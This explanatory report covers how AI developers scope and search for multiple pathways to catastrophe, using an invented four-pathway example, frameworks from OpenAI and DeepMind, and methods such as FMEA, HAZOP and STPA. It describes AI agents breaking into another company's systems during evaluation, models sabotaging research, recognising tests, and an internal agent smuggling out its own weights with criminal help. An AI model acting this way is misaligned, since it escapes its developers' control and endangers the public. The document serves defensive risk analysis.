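# Completeness of risk mitigation when several harm pathways are open at once

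## Why blocking one pathway does not remove the risk

Risk mitigation is the part of safety engineering that aims to make accidents and attacks less likely or less damaging. An accident or attack involving an advanced AI system may be catastrophic, and there is usually more than one route to it. A criminal group might get dangerous help from a model through its public interface, or steal the model and run it privately. The model might also cause the harm itself. In a mitigation analysis, engineers list these routes, decide what to do about each, and estimate how much risk remains.

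Most of the methods come from older industries. Van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, traces the structured ones to the decades after the Second World War, when aviation was growing and people worried about nuclear plants. By contrast, AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, assign mitigations to each threshold and test models against the thresholds, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). This approach shows how dangerous a model could be, but not how the harm would come about or by how many routes.

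### The terms

A *hazard* is a property or condition of a system that can lead to harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, usually treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can be used for medical research or for a weapon. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the word more broadly, as any event or activity that could cause harm. The narrower definition is more useful for counting pathways to harm because it separates the existing condition from the events that follow from it.

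A *pathway* is a chain of events that leads from a hazard to a specified harm. Chin's shortest example goes from a model with weapons-relevant capabilities to the release of a chemical or biological agent, and then to mass injury and death. A usable description needs more detail, because nobody can put a protection at a step that the description leaves out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends naming the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, each intermediate event in causal order (including human actions), the points where existing protections may hold or fail, and the final harm.

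A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a pathway less likely or reduces its harm. A *barrier* is a mitigation meant to stop a pathway at a particular step, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A stock of medicines that saves some of the victims is a mitigation but not a barrier. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that releasing the weights is irreversible. A developer can open a closed model later, but once the weights are public, it can no longer restrict access, watch how people use the model or withdraw it.

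A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer may base its decision to deploy on a safety case, so any claim that the mitigations are complete tends to appear in it.

### One barrier is enough, or it isn't

Within a single pathway, harm occurs only if every step does. Van Vroonhoven gives the simplest formula for this, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a dangerous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. A barrier that reduces either factor to zero reduces P to zero, and one that halves either factor halves P. The defender can therefore pick the step that is easiest to block and ignore the rest.

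Across pathways the position reverses. The harm follows if any one of them runs to its end, so a perfect barrier on one leaves the others exactly as dangerous as they were. To prevent the harm altogether, the defender needs a barrier on every pathway, or a barrier at some step that several pathways have in common. (A fault tree, the diagram that engineers use for this, draws the two situations as AND gates and OR gates.)

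Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards so that others remain if one fails. These safeguards only help on the pathways they cover. For example, a developer can put five layers of safeguards on its public interface and still have done nothing to prevent theft.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model (one that works covertly against its developer's intentions) could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances as a model under oversight. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. This reasoning is sound for every pathway that requires both abilities, so *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) looks for pathways to severe harm that don't require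 both.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because someone had access to a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed.

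These counter-examples are suggestive but not decisive. Both were human mistakes in conventional software, and Knight's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as the financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's own threshold, significant harm to humanity, is higher still. The cases don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but they give some reason to doubt that severe harm requires those two abilities, a premise on which the whole argument depends.

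### The four-pathway example

The rest of the argument is easier to follow with numbers. The developer below is invented, and so is every figure attached to it. It runs a capable model as a hosted service, uses AI agents internally, and worries about one specified catastrophe, which could come about in four ways:

| Pathway | Starting chance per year | With A cut by 90% | With A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
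| A: misuse through the developer's hosted service | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| B: misuse of stolen weights | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| C: an internal AI agent acting outside its authority | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| D: misuse of another developer's comparable open-weight model | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Sum | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The sum of the four pathways' probabilities is an upper bound on the chance of the catastrophe. Over 1,000 such years, pathway A would run to its end in 20, B in 8, C in 6 and D in 4. If these are all different years, the catastrophe happens in 38 years out of 1,000, or 3.8%. If two or more pathways run to their end in the same year, the number of bad years is lower, but at least 20, since A alone accounts for that many. If the four pathways are independent, the true figure is about 3.75%, so the sum is close enough for most purposes.

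Suppose the developer puts all its effort into A, misuse of the hosted service, and cuts it by 90%. The sum falls by only 47%, from 3.8% to 2.0%. Removing A entirely would lower the sum by another 0.2 points, to 1.8%, and further spending on the hosted service could not reduce it any more. Even that figure assumes that B, C and D stay the same, but they may rise if some of the people shut out of A turn to another pathway, an effect known as displacement.

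Measures that block one pathway can't simply be carried over to the others, mostly because they act at steps that the other pathways don't contain. For example, monitoring on a hosted service doesn't cover a thief who runs the weights on his own machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, grouping pathways by the mitigations that work on them. Against misuse through the service, it proposes training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and restricting access to vetted users. Against theft, it proposes security measures such as limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own authority. For a misaligned system, it applies an idea from computer security and treats the AI as an untrusted insider. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates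 containment measures, which control access to the model itself, from deployment measures, which control what people do with it.

D is the difficult one because it involves none of the developer's own systems. It is also plausible. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models are rapidly closing the gap with closed ones and already seem to match or surpass them in some domains. Users can remove such a model's safeguards by training it further. However, Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk at the frontier to concentrate among well-resourced actors. That would fit D being the smallest of the four, but it doesn't justify estimating D's risk as zero.

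Developers can partly address this problem by targeting a capability that several pathways depend on. If the developer could delete the dangerous knowledge from its model, the risk from A and B would fall, and perhaps the risk from C, but not the risk from D. However, Shah and colleagues report that this kind of deletion has so far been technically elusive and may do too much damage to legitimate uses.

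A barrier near the harm end of the chain covers more pathways than one placed earlier. If the catastrophe were an attack on critical infrastructure, rapid patching of that infrastructure would help against all four pathways, no matter whose model the attacker used. But if a shared barrier fails, every pathway loses that protection at once. Van Vroonhoven says an evaluator might well find it unacceptable for a single control to cover two independent risks.

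### Three things "complete" can mean

A developer that calls its mitigations complete may mean that it has found every pathway, that every pathway it found has a mitigation, or that the total remaining risk is acceptable. Each claim needs different evidence, and a plan can satisfy any of them while failing another.

The claim to have found every pathway is the hardest to support, because nothing in a list shows that a pathway is missing from it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noted that the company's framework tracks misuse, machine-learning research and development, and misalignment, but leaves out mistakes, harms that arise among several agents, and combinations of these categories. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledge that their own four risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to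 help it smuggle out its own weights. In the four-pathway example, that would be B and C at once, and a team that assigned each to a different department could easily miss it.

Checking that every pathway found has a mitigation resembles bookkeeping. It is also what "completeness" means in the medical-device standard ISO 14971, which has a clause headed "Completeness of risk control" (ISO, 2019). Van Vroonhoven explains that the check confirms the manufacturer has addressed all the dangerous situations it identified and finished the control work. A manufacturer that identified few such situations can therefore pass easily.

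The standard has a separate clause on overall residual risk because, as van Vroonhoven explains, several small risks that are each acceptable can add up to an unexpectedly big one. Judging the total requires a limit to compare it with. Campos and colleagues call this limit a risk tolerance and treat it as a total that a developer divides among all its scenarios. They would prefer regulators to set it, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Writing in early 2025, they found no AI developer that explicitly stated its risk tolerance.

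Take a limit of 1% a year, picked purely for the comparison, and four plans that the invented developer might adopt:

| Plan | Every pathway found? | Every found pathway mitigated? | Sum that remains | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find all four; cut A by 90%; leave the rest | Yes | No | 2.0% | No |
| Find all four; halve each | Yes | Yes | 1.9% | No |
| Find all four; cut A, B and C by 90%; leave D | Yes | No | 0.74% | Yes |
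| Miss D; cut A, B and C by 90% | No | Yes | 0.74% | Yes |

(Since these sums are upper bounds, "yes" in the last column is safe, while "no" strictly means that the figures cannot support a "yes".)

A plan that halves the risk from every pathway looks tidy, with a mitigation in each row, but it leaves almost as much risk as a plan that mitigates only A. You can tell very little about a mitigation's strength from its presence in the plan. Deliberately leaving D unmitigated looks worse on paper, yet the plan that does so leaves well under half as much risk as the one that halves every pathway.

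The last two plans carry the same actual risk, but in the plan that misses D, the developer adds up only A, B and C and reports 0.34%, less than half the true figure. It has a mitigation for everything on its list, and it is within the limit partly by luck. If a stronger open-weight model then appears and D doubles to 0.8%, the total rises to 1.14%. A developer that had D on its list can notice this and press for better public defences, or at least stop calling the risk acceptable, while one that missed D goes on reporting 0.34%. Estimating how much may be missing from the list is a separate task with its own methods.

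A developer first defines which harms, systems and people the analysis covers. It then finds the pathways, maps how their events combine, checks what they share, and predicts where harm will move once one pathway closes. Only then can it sensibly choose mitigations, calculate the remaining risk, estimate what it has missed, and hand the result to someone else for review.

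## Deciding which harms, systems and people the analysis covers

The invented developer had to decide which catastrophe to count, whose models to include, which stages of a model's life to cover, and whether to count risk that would exist without the developer before it could arrive at 3.8% a year. These decisions set the scope of the analysis, and they come before the search for pathways because analysts don't look for what the scope rules out. They also limit what a safety case can claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that claim to "a given context", so evidence from one context doesn't automatically carry over to another.

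### Which harm, and in which system

OpenAI has used two very different thresholds for the size of harm that counts. According to Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties, includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

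A high threshold focuses the analysis on losses that nobody could repair and leaves fewer scenarios to study, while a low one gives analysts more past incidents to learn from. The threshold also affects which causes they can reasonably leave out. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set aside mistakes, meaning cases where an AI system causes harm without realising it. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They argue that ordinary testing already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI, but they admit that this is partly because their threshold for severe harm is so high. The CrowdStrike update alone cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK, so the argument is much weaker at a threshold of $1 billion, and an analyst who uses that threshold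 needs another reason to leave mistakes out.

The words "single incident" also narrow the scope. A campaign that slowly distorts public opinion could do a lot of damage without causing 50 deaths in any one event.

The next choice is whether to analyze the model alone or the system around it. A bare model is easier to test, and the results apply to every product that uses it. But harm comes from a model combined with tools, supporting software and users, which is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems. Tests of the model alone can also understate what it can do. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound, because better supporting software or better ways of drawing out a model's abilities may reveal more later. In the four-pathway example, the developer can test its own hosted system for pathway A. For B and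 D, the attacker chooses the tools, so the developer has to assume they are good.

### Stages before release

Safety policies were supposed to cover more than public release, although there is a reasonable case for concentrating on it. Most potential misusers get access at that point, and companies test unreleased products all the time without hurting outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as protocols for the risks of developing models as well as deploying them. The risk assessment in OpenAI's governance framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

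Events in 2026 made that boundary hard to defend. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring. The same month, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

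A pathway can also span more than one stage. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, internal models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors. A model could fudge some experimental results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and the harm might appear only after the company releases the next model. An analysis that starts at release would cover only the last steps of this pathway and miss the earlier interference, which would have been the easiest step to block.

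OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that the analysis cover training itself. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

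*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the case must address alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. The senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, and a newly discovered vulnerability that undermines the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

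The proposal makes a persuasive case that if a model can act on the outside world during training, the analysis has to start there. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. Responding to the guideline headed "Residual risk completeness", the blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He presumably means that a list of remaining risks includes only those somebody thought of. He would also count an attempt by a model as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

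OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A model can be stolen during any of these stages, and the developer's reviews no longer apply to the stolen model, so an analyst should treat the period after a theft as a separate stage.

### Who acts

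The actors can be outside users, thieves, employees or the AI itself. Within each group, skill and effort matter. OpenAI's tiers for chemical and biological risk place a model that helps novices create known threats at Tier 2, and one that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat at Tier 3. Researchers can measure fairly directly how much a model helps novices, who far outnumber experts. But experts start much closer to being able to cause harm, so you can infer little about them from a finding about novices.

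Testers also tend to put in less effort than a determined attacker would. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating by giving the red team (the people who try to break the safeguards) extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the mitigations.

Employees are easy to overlook because they work for the defender. According to Transformer, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model that lack the public version's guardrails, and a malicious insider could direct one to hand over its own weights or carry out a cyberattack. The four-pathway example has no row labelled "employee". The simplest solution is to define an agent's authority in pathway C as what the company permits, regardless of what the person using the agent says. Pathway C then covers an attack on a power company that an employee orders an agent to carry out, even if the agent obeys the employee perfectly.

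### Total risk or added risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of the catastrophe, regardless of whose model is involved. Marginal risk is only the increase that this developer's model causes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the marginal view and limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable.

There is a good argument for measuring marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what difference the release makes, and it has little control over anything else. The argument for measuring absolute risk, the total from all sources, is that an attack does the same harm to its victims whichever model the attacker used. Society's tolerance for a catastrophe is also naturally a limit on the total risk.

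In the four-pathway example, D is misuse of another developer's open-weight model. Whether D counts depends on whether the analysis uses the sum over all pathways or only the increase due to the developer's own model. The sum is 3.8%. Without the developer's model, only D remains. If D is 0.4% with or without that model, the increase is 3.8% − 0.4% = 3.4%, which excludes D.

If the developer cuts A, B and C by 90%, the increase is 0.34%. The developer that missed D reported the same figure as its total, but here it is correct because the question is narrower. Comparing it with a limit meant for the total would be a mistake.

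Even on the marginal view, the developer has to estimate D, because some of the people behind A might have used the open-weight model if its hosted service didn't exist. D would then be higher than 0.4%, and the increase in risk from the developer's model would be smaller than 3.4%.

Marginal risk has a worse problem when many developers use it at once. If ten companies have equally capable models and a criminal would settle for any of them, removing one company just sends the criminal to another. Each company can therefore truthfully report that it adds almost no risk, even though together they supply all of it.

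One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI defines its Tier 2 for chemical and biological risk by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The measured help therefore doesn't shrink when a competitor later releases a dangerous model, such as a strong open-weight one, but it is no longer strictly the difference that one release makes.

### Developers' categories and the gaps between them

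Shah and colleagues at DeepMind divide AI risks by cause. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. In mistakes, the AI doesn't know its output will cause harm. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one person's behaviour or any one system would not have prevented the harm. Their approach concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. It also defers goal drift and new kinds of risk from superintelligence to future work.

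OpenAI sorts mainly by type of harm, and its list has changed:

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under research | Covered, with fewer safeguards |
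| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Handled outside the framework | Covered, approach exploratory |
| Autonomy or loss of control | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; other parts under research | Covered, tiers largely exploratory |

The Preparedness Framework may soon change again. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

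Future of Being Human compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Acute, quantifiable risks appear throughout. Harmful manipulation appears where the law requires disclosure but is missing from most of the frameworks companies designed for themselves. The paper is a preprint, which its author rewrote from a draft produced with Anthropic's model Fable 5. However, the documents are public, so anyone can check the comparison.

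Neither set of categories covers every case. The power-grid agent that burns out a line has no malicious user and isn't evading anyone's control, so it fits poorly into OpenAI's categories. DeepMind has a category for it but sets that category aside. Loss of control without misalignment is also hard to classify. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an argument by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding.

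Harms that combine two categories are harder to notice, because each half looks harmless. Suppose an internal agent is trying to get its own weights out and a criminal group wants to run them. The misuse team concludes that the group can't get past the company's security. The alignment team concludes that the agent can't do much with copied weights because it has no outside servers. Each conclusion is correct for that actor alone, so neither team investigates further, but together the agent could copy the weights out and the group could run them on its servers.

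Shah and colleagues expect mitigations from each category to address most of the risk when categories combine, though they leave room for research on measures specific to combinations. That seems right when the mitigation restricts a step that the combined pathway still needs, such as copying weights. The expectation fails when a team's conclusion depends on the actor lacking something, because an accomplice may supply it.

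When a combination belongs to two pathways, it is safest to count it under both. The sum of B and C then counts the event twice, but it is still an upper bound. If each team leaves the event to the other, the sum can fall below the true chance.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to meet these duties. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code calls for both systemic risk estimation and systemic risk modelling. Measure 3.3, on modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and researchers have not agreed on what they are. Jackson and colleagues favour combining estimates with scenarios that map "causal pathways from hazard to harm". OpenAI says it identifies systemic risks and develops "risk scenarios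 and threat models" for how they might occur. A developer could fit that description by writing a separate scenario for each risk, without examining how the risks combine.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its SB 53 document, so its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion shows how one developer applies the law. The phrase "materially contribute" brings into scope a model that supplies one step of an attack, even if people or other software do the rest.

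SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical wording on internal use. According to Transformer, both require developers to explain how they assess and manage the risk of catastrophe from using their own models internally. Developers must also review whether their mitigations are adequate when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". These clauses partly settle which stages of a model's use the analysis must cover, but they don't mention interactions between pathways or set a minimum standard for the analysis.

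As of December 2026, developers decide most of the scope of the analysis themselves. SB 53, which is in force, requires the largest developers to report on internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and they can do so privately. The RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which could in theory specify what reports must contain. California's requirements may also become clearer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California as still making choices about implementation that will matter well beyond the state.

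### The case for a narrow scope

Researchers can test a narrow claim. An experiment could disprove "this model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a known pathogen", but it's hard to imagine one that would settle whether "this model is safe". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from the premise that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify and bound failure modes, but that nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They restrict their own work to catastrophic misuse in a few domains and parts of loss of control.

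Practical constraints sometimes limit which harms an analysis can cover. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats.

A risk can be large but hard to measure. OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023, dropped it in April 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's criteria, and brought much of it back in May 2026 as harmful manipulation. Future of Being Human finds little evidence that the risk suddenly rose in the year before its return. Instead, regulators in California and the EU had begun to influence OpenAI's list of tracked risks. The paper identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost, of which only severity describes how bad the harm would be.

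In 2025, OpenAI moved its handling of persuasion to its usage policies and misuse investigations. These had no published thresholds or commitments made in advance, so outsiders had much less to check. An analysis with a narrow scope is easier to trust when it lists what it leaves out, explains why, and names who is responsible for it instead.

### A scope statement for the example

The invented developer could write its scope like this:

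| Choice | Scope |
|---|---|
| Harm | A single incident that disrupts critical infrastructure and causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Systems | The developer's models with their tools, software and users; comparable open-weight models with any tools an attacker could plausibly add |
| Stages | Training, testing, internal use, public release and after theft |
| Actors | Outside users, thieves, employees and AI agents |
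| Kind of risk | Total risk per year from A, B, C and D, with the increase due to the developer's own model reported separately |
| Combinations | Counted under every pathway they involve |
| Left out | Gradual harms with no single incident; misuse of other developers' hosted models; attacks without AI |

Mistakes by internal agents fall under C. The developer gives its agents no authority over infrastructure, so an agent could cause this harm only if it exceeded its authority, knowingly or not.

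The developer leaves gradual harms to its policy team, which needs different methods for them. It leaves other companies' hosted models to those companies, because they can monitor their users and cut them off. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, so the analysis includes D. The developer leaves attacks without AI to the infrastructure's operators. The 3.8% therefore covers only these four pathways, and the chance of such an incident from any cause could be higher.

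## Finding the pathways

Once the hypothetical developer has settled its scope, it can start listing pathways. Each of the four in the example can happen in many ways. Almost anyone will think of the obvious forms of A. A search method is worth the effort if it also finds pathways that are easier to miss. These include D, misuse of another company's open-weight model, and the combination of B and C, in which an internal agent copies the weights out and a criminal group runs them.

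AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but they describe no systematic method, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Older industries have several such methods, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

### Starting from parts and functions

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team works upward from the individual parts of a system. The team lists every part and every way it could fail. For each failure, it writes down the cause, the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system and how anyone would notice. Most teams also score the failures for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to decide which to deal with first.

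The invented developer's system includes a service that issues access keys to staff. A key might stay valid after an employee leaves. The immediate effect is that a former employee can still log in. The effect on the system is that he could download the weights or sell the key to someone who would, which is pathway B. Nobody would notice unless they compared the live keys with the staff list. A row like this takes a few minutes to write and suggests a mitigation.

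FMEA works well when a single broken part can start a pathway. It is weaker when harm needs two failures at once, because the team considers each failure separately. It can also miss harm that happens while every part works as intended. It could miss the combination of B and C, for example, because reading the weights may be a normal part of the agent's job.

AI adds another difficulty. Engineers can break a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, but nobody can yet do this with a neural network. An FMEA is therefore likely to list the whole model in one row, with "gives a harmful output" as its failure mode, which tells the team almost nothing.

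A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what the system is supposed to do. A small team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "other than" and "late", to each function in turn. Each guide word suggests a way the function could deviate from its purpose. The team then decides whether the deviation is possible, what would cause it and what it would lead to.

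Suppose the function is "copy the finished model from the training servers to the servers that run the hosted service". Five of the guide words give:

| Guide word | Deviation | Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| No | The copy never arrives | None; the launch is late |
| More | The transfer leaves an extra copy on a backup server | B |
| Other than | The copy goes to a contractor's machine | B |
| As well as | An internal agent reads the weights during the transfer | C, and also B if it passes them on |
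| Late | Staff delete old copies months after they should | B |

A team that applies "as well as" will find the first half of the combination, and will probably find the second half if it goes on to consider who might want the weights. This method takes a lot of tedious work. Seven guide words applied to 200 functions make 1,400 questions, and many of the answers will be as harmless as the one in the first row.

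A HAZOP covers only the functions on the team's list. If the developer performs all of those functions, D won't appear. But the team could add functions that other organisations perform, such as "the grid operator installs security updates". Applying the guide word "late" to that function leads straight to D and the other three pathways.

### Starting from decisions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method by the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. It treats accidents as failures to control a system, whether or not any part has broken. Mylius sets out its four stages:

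1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For each command (a "control action"), they look for ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
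4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios.

In pathway C, one control action is "the operations team suspends an agent's access". If the team never does so, an agent that has exceeded its authority keeps operating. If the team suspends the wrong agent, the others may lose the agent that was monitoring them. A suspension can also come too late, after the agent has reached an outside system, or end too soon, before anyone knows what happened.

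The fourth stage often produces the most useful material. The suspension might come late because the alert went to someone on holiday, a dashboard wrongly showed the agent as idle, or a manager wanted the job finished first. Only the dashboard error is a fault in the ordinary sense, so an FMEA could easily miss the other two causes.

Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical AI company whose internal research agent might leak proprietary code. Some of the causes he found were software bugs, and others were organisational or human, such as security staff without the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resisted. The example shows what kinds of causes STPA can find, but gives little evidence of how much more it finds than other methods. Mylius worked on paper and compared his results with a published safety case sketch that, as he says, was not meant to be exhaustive. He also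 accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

He cites a more practical trial at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for ten part-time months of work, if the judgement about what would have happened is right. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote the report that makes this judgement.

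Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, think STPA needs adapting for AI, partly because the capabilities of AI systems can be probabilistic and spread across several components. A valve told to close normally closes or jams, but a model told to refuse dangerous requests may refuse 99 times and comply the hundredth. An instruction to a model is therefore weaker evidence of what will happen than a command to a valve in a chemical plant.

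Whether STPA finds D depends on where the analysts draw the system boundary. In Mylius's demonstration, the system is the company, and the internet lies outside it. With that boundary, D would not appear on the diagram. If the analysts include the open-weight model's developer and the infrastructure operators, they will notice that nobody on the diagram can withdraw the model.

### Starting from lists, incidents and attacks

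A taxonomy is a ready-made list of hazard types. The analyst considers how each type could arise in this system. It's quick, and it reminds people of risks outside their own specialty. An entry for misuse of openly released models would lead the analyst to D in about a minute. Lists from other fields can help too. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest adapting MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that computer attackers use. For example, its entry on phishing leads to a pathway in which AI writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim.

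A list contains only what its writers thought of. It can also narrow the analyst's thinking, since people who have just read 50 examples tend to come up with a similar 51st. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method carries this risk.

In a search led by past incidents, the analyst breaks an accident into steps and checks whether each could happen at the developer being assessed. The CrowdStrike crash needed a privileged update channel, a faulty file and checks that didn't catch it. The invented developer might then check whether it sends software updates to any power or water companies. If it does, an internal agent that writes a faulty update is a form of C that probably nobody had considered. Incidents are persuasive because nobody can dismiss them as science fiction, but they lag behind capabilities. Before July 2026, such a search would probably have given little weight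 to agents that break into another company's systems during an evaluation.

A red team attacks the system, and a successful attack proves that part of the pathway is possible. A failed attack proves much less, since tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise a test and adapt to it. Nobody will let a red team attack a working power grid, so it can try only the early steps of a pathway. A team that the developer hires to attack its own service won't find D at all.

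### Sampling the whole space

Wisakanto and colleagues combine several of these approaches. Probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence during the Apollo programme and later became standard in nuclear power, estimates how likely each chain of events is and how bad its outcome would be. In adapting it for AI, they acknowledge that nobody can list every way an AI system could cause harm. Assessors therefore take a sample, using a taxonomy to spread it across the full range of possibilities.

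The taxonomy divides a system and its setting into "aspects" of four kinds:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about a risky subject, such as biology or cybersecurity.
- Affordances are the inputs, tools, access and surroundings that let it act.
- Impact domains are where the harm lands: on individuals, society or the biosphere.

Each category branches into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for full coverage only at the top three levels. The individual hazards are examples, and assessors have to add the ones that fit their own system. Some categories overlap on purpose, because a strict division would make interactions harder to see.

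Assessors then use three techniques to turn aspects into hazards. In *bottleneck analysis*, they hold every aspect but one fixed and imagine that one at the highest level plausible for the system. For example, if an internal agent stayed as capable as it is today but could send anything anywhere over the internet, it could send out the weights. The assessors have then found half of the B-and-C combination without assuming any improvement in the model.

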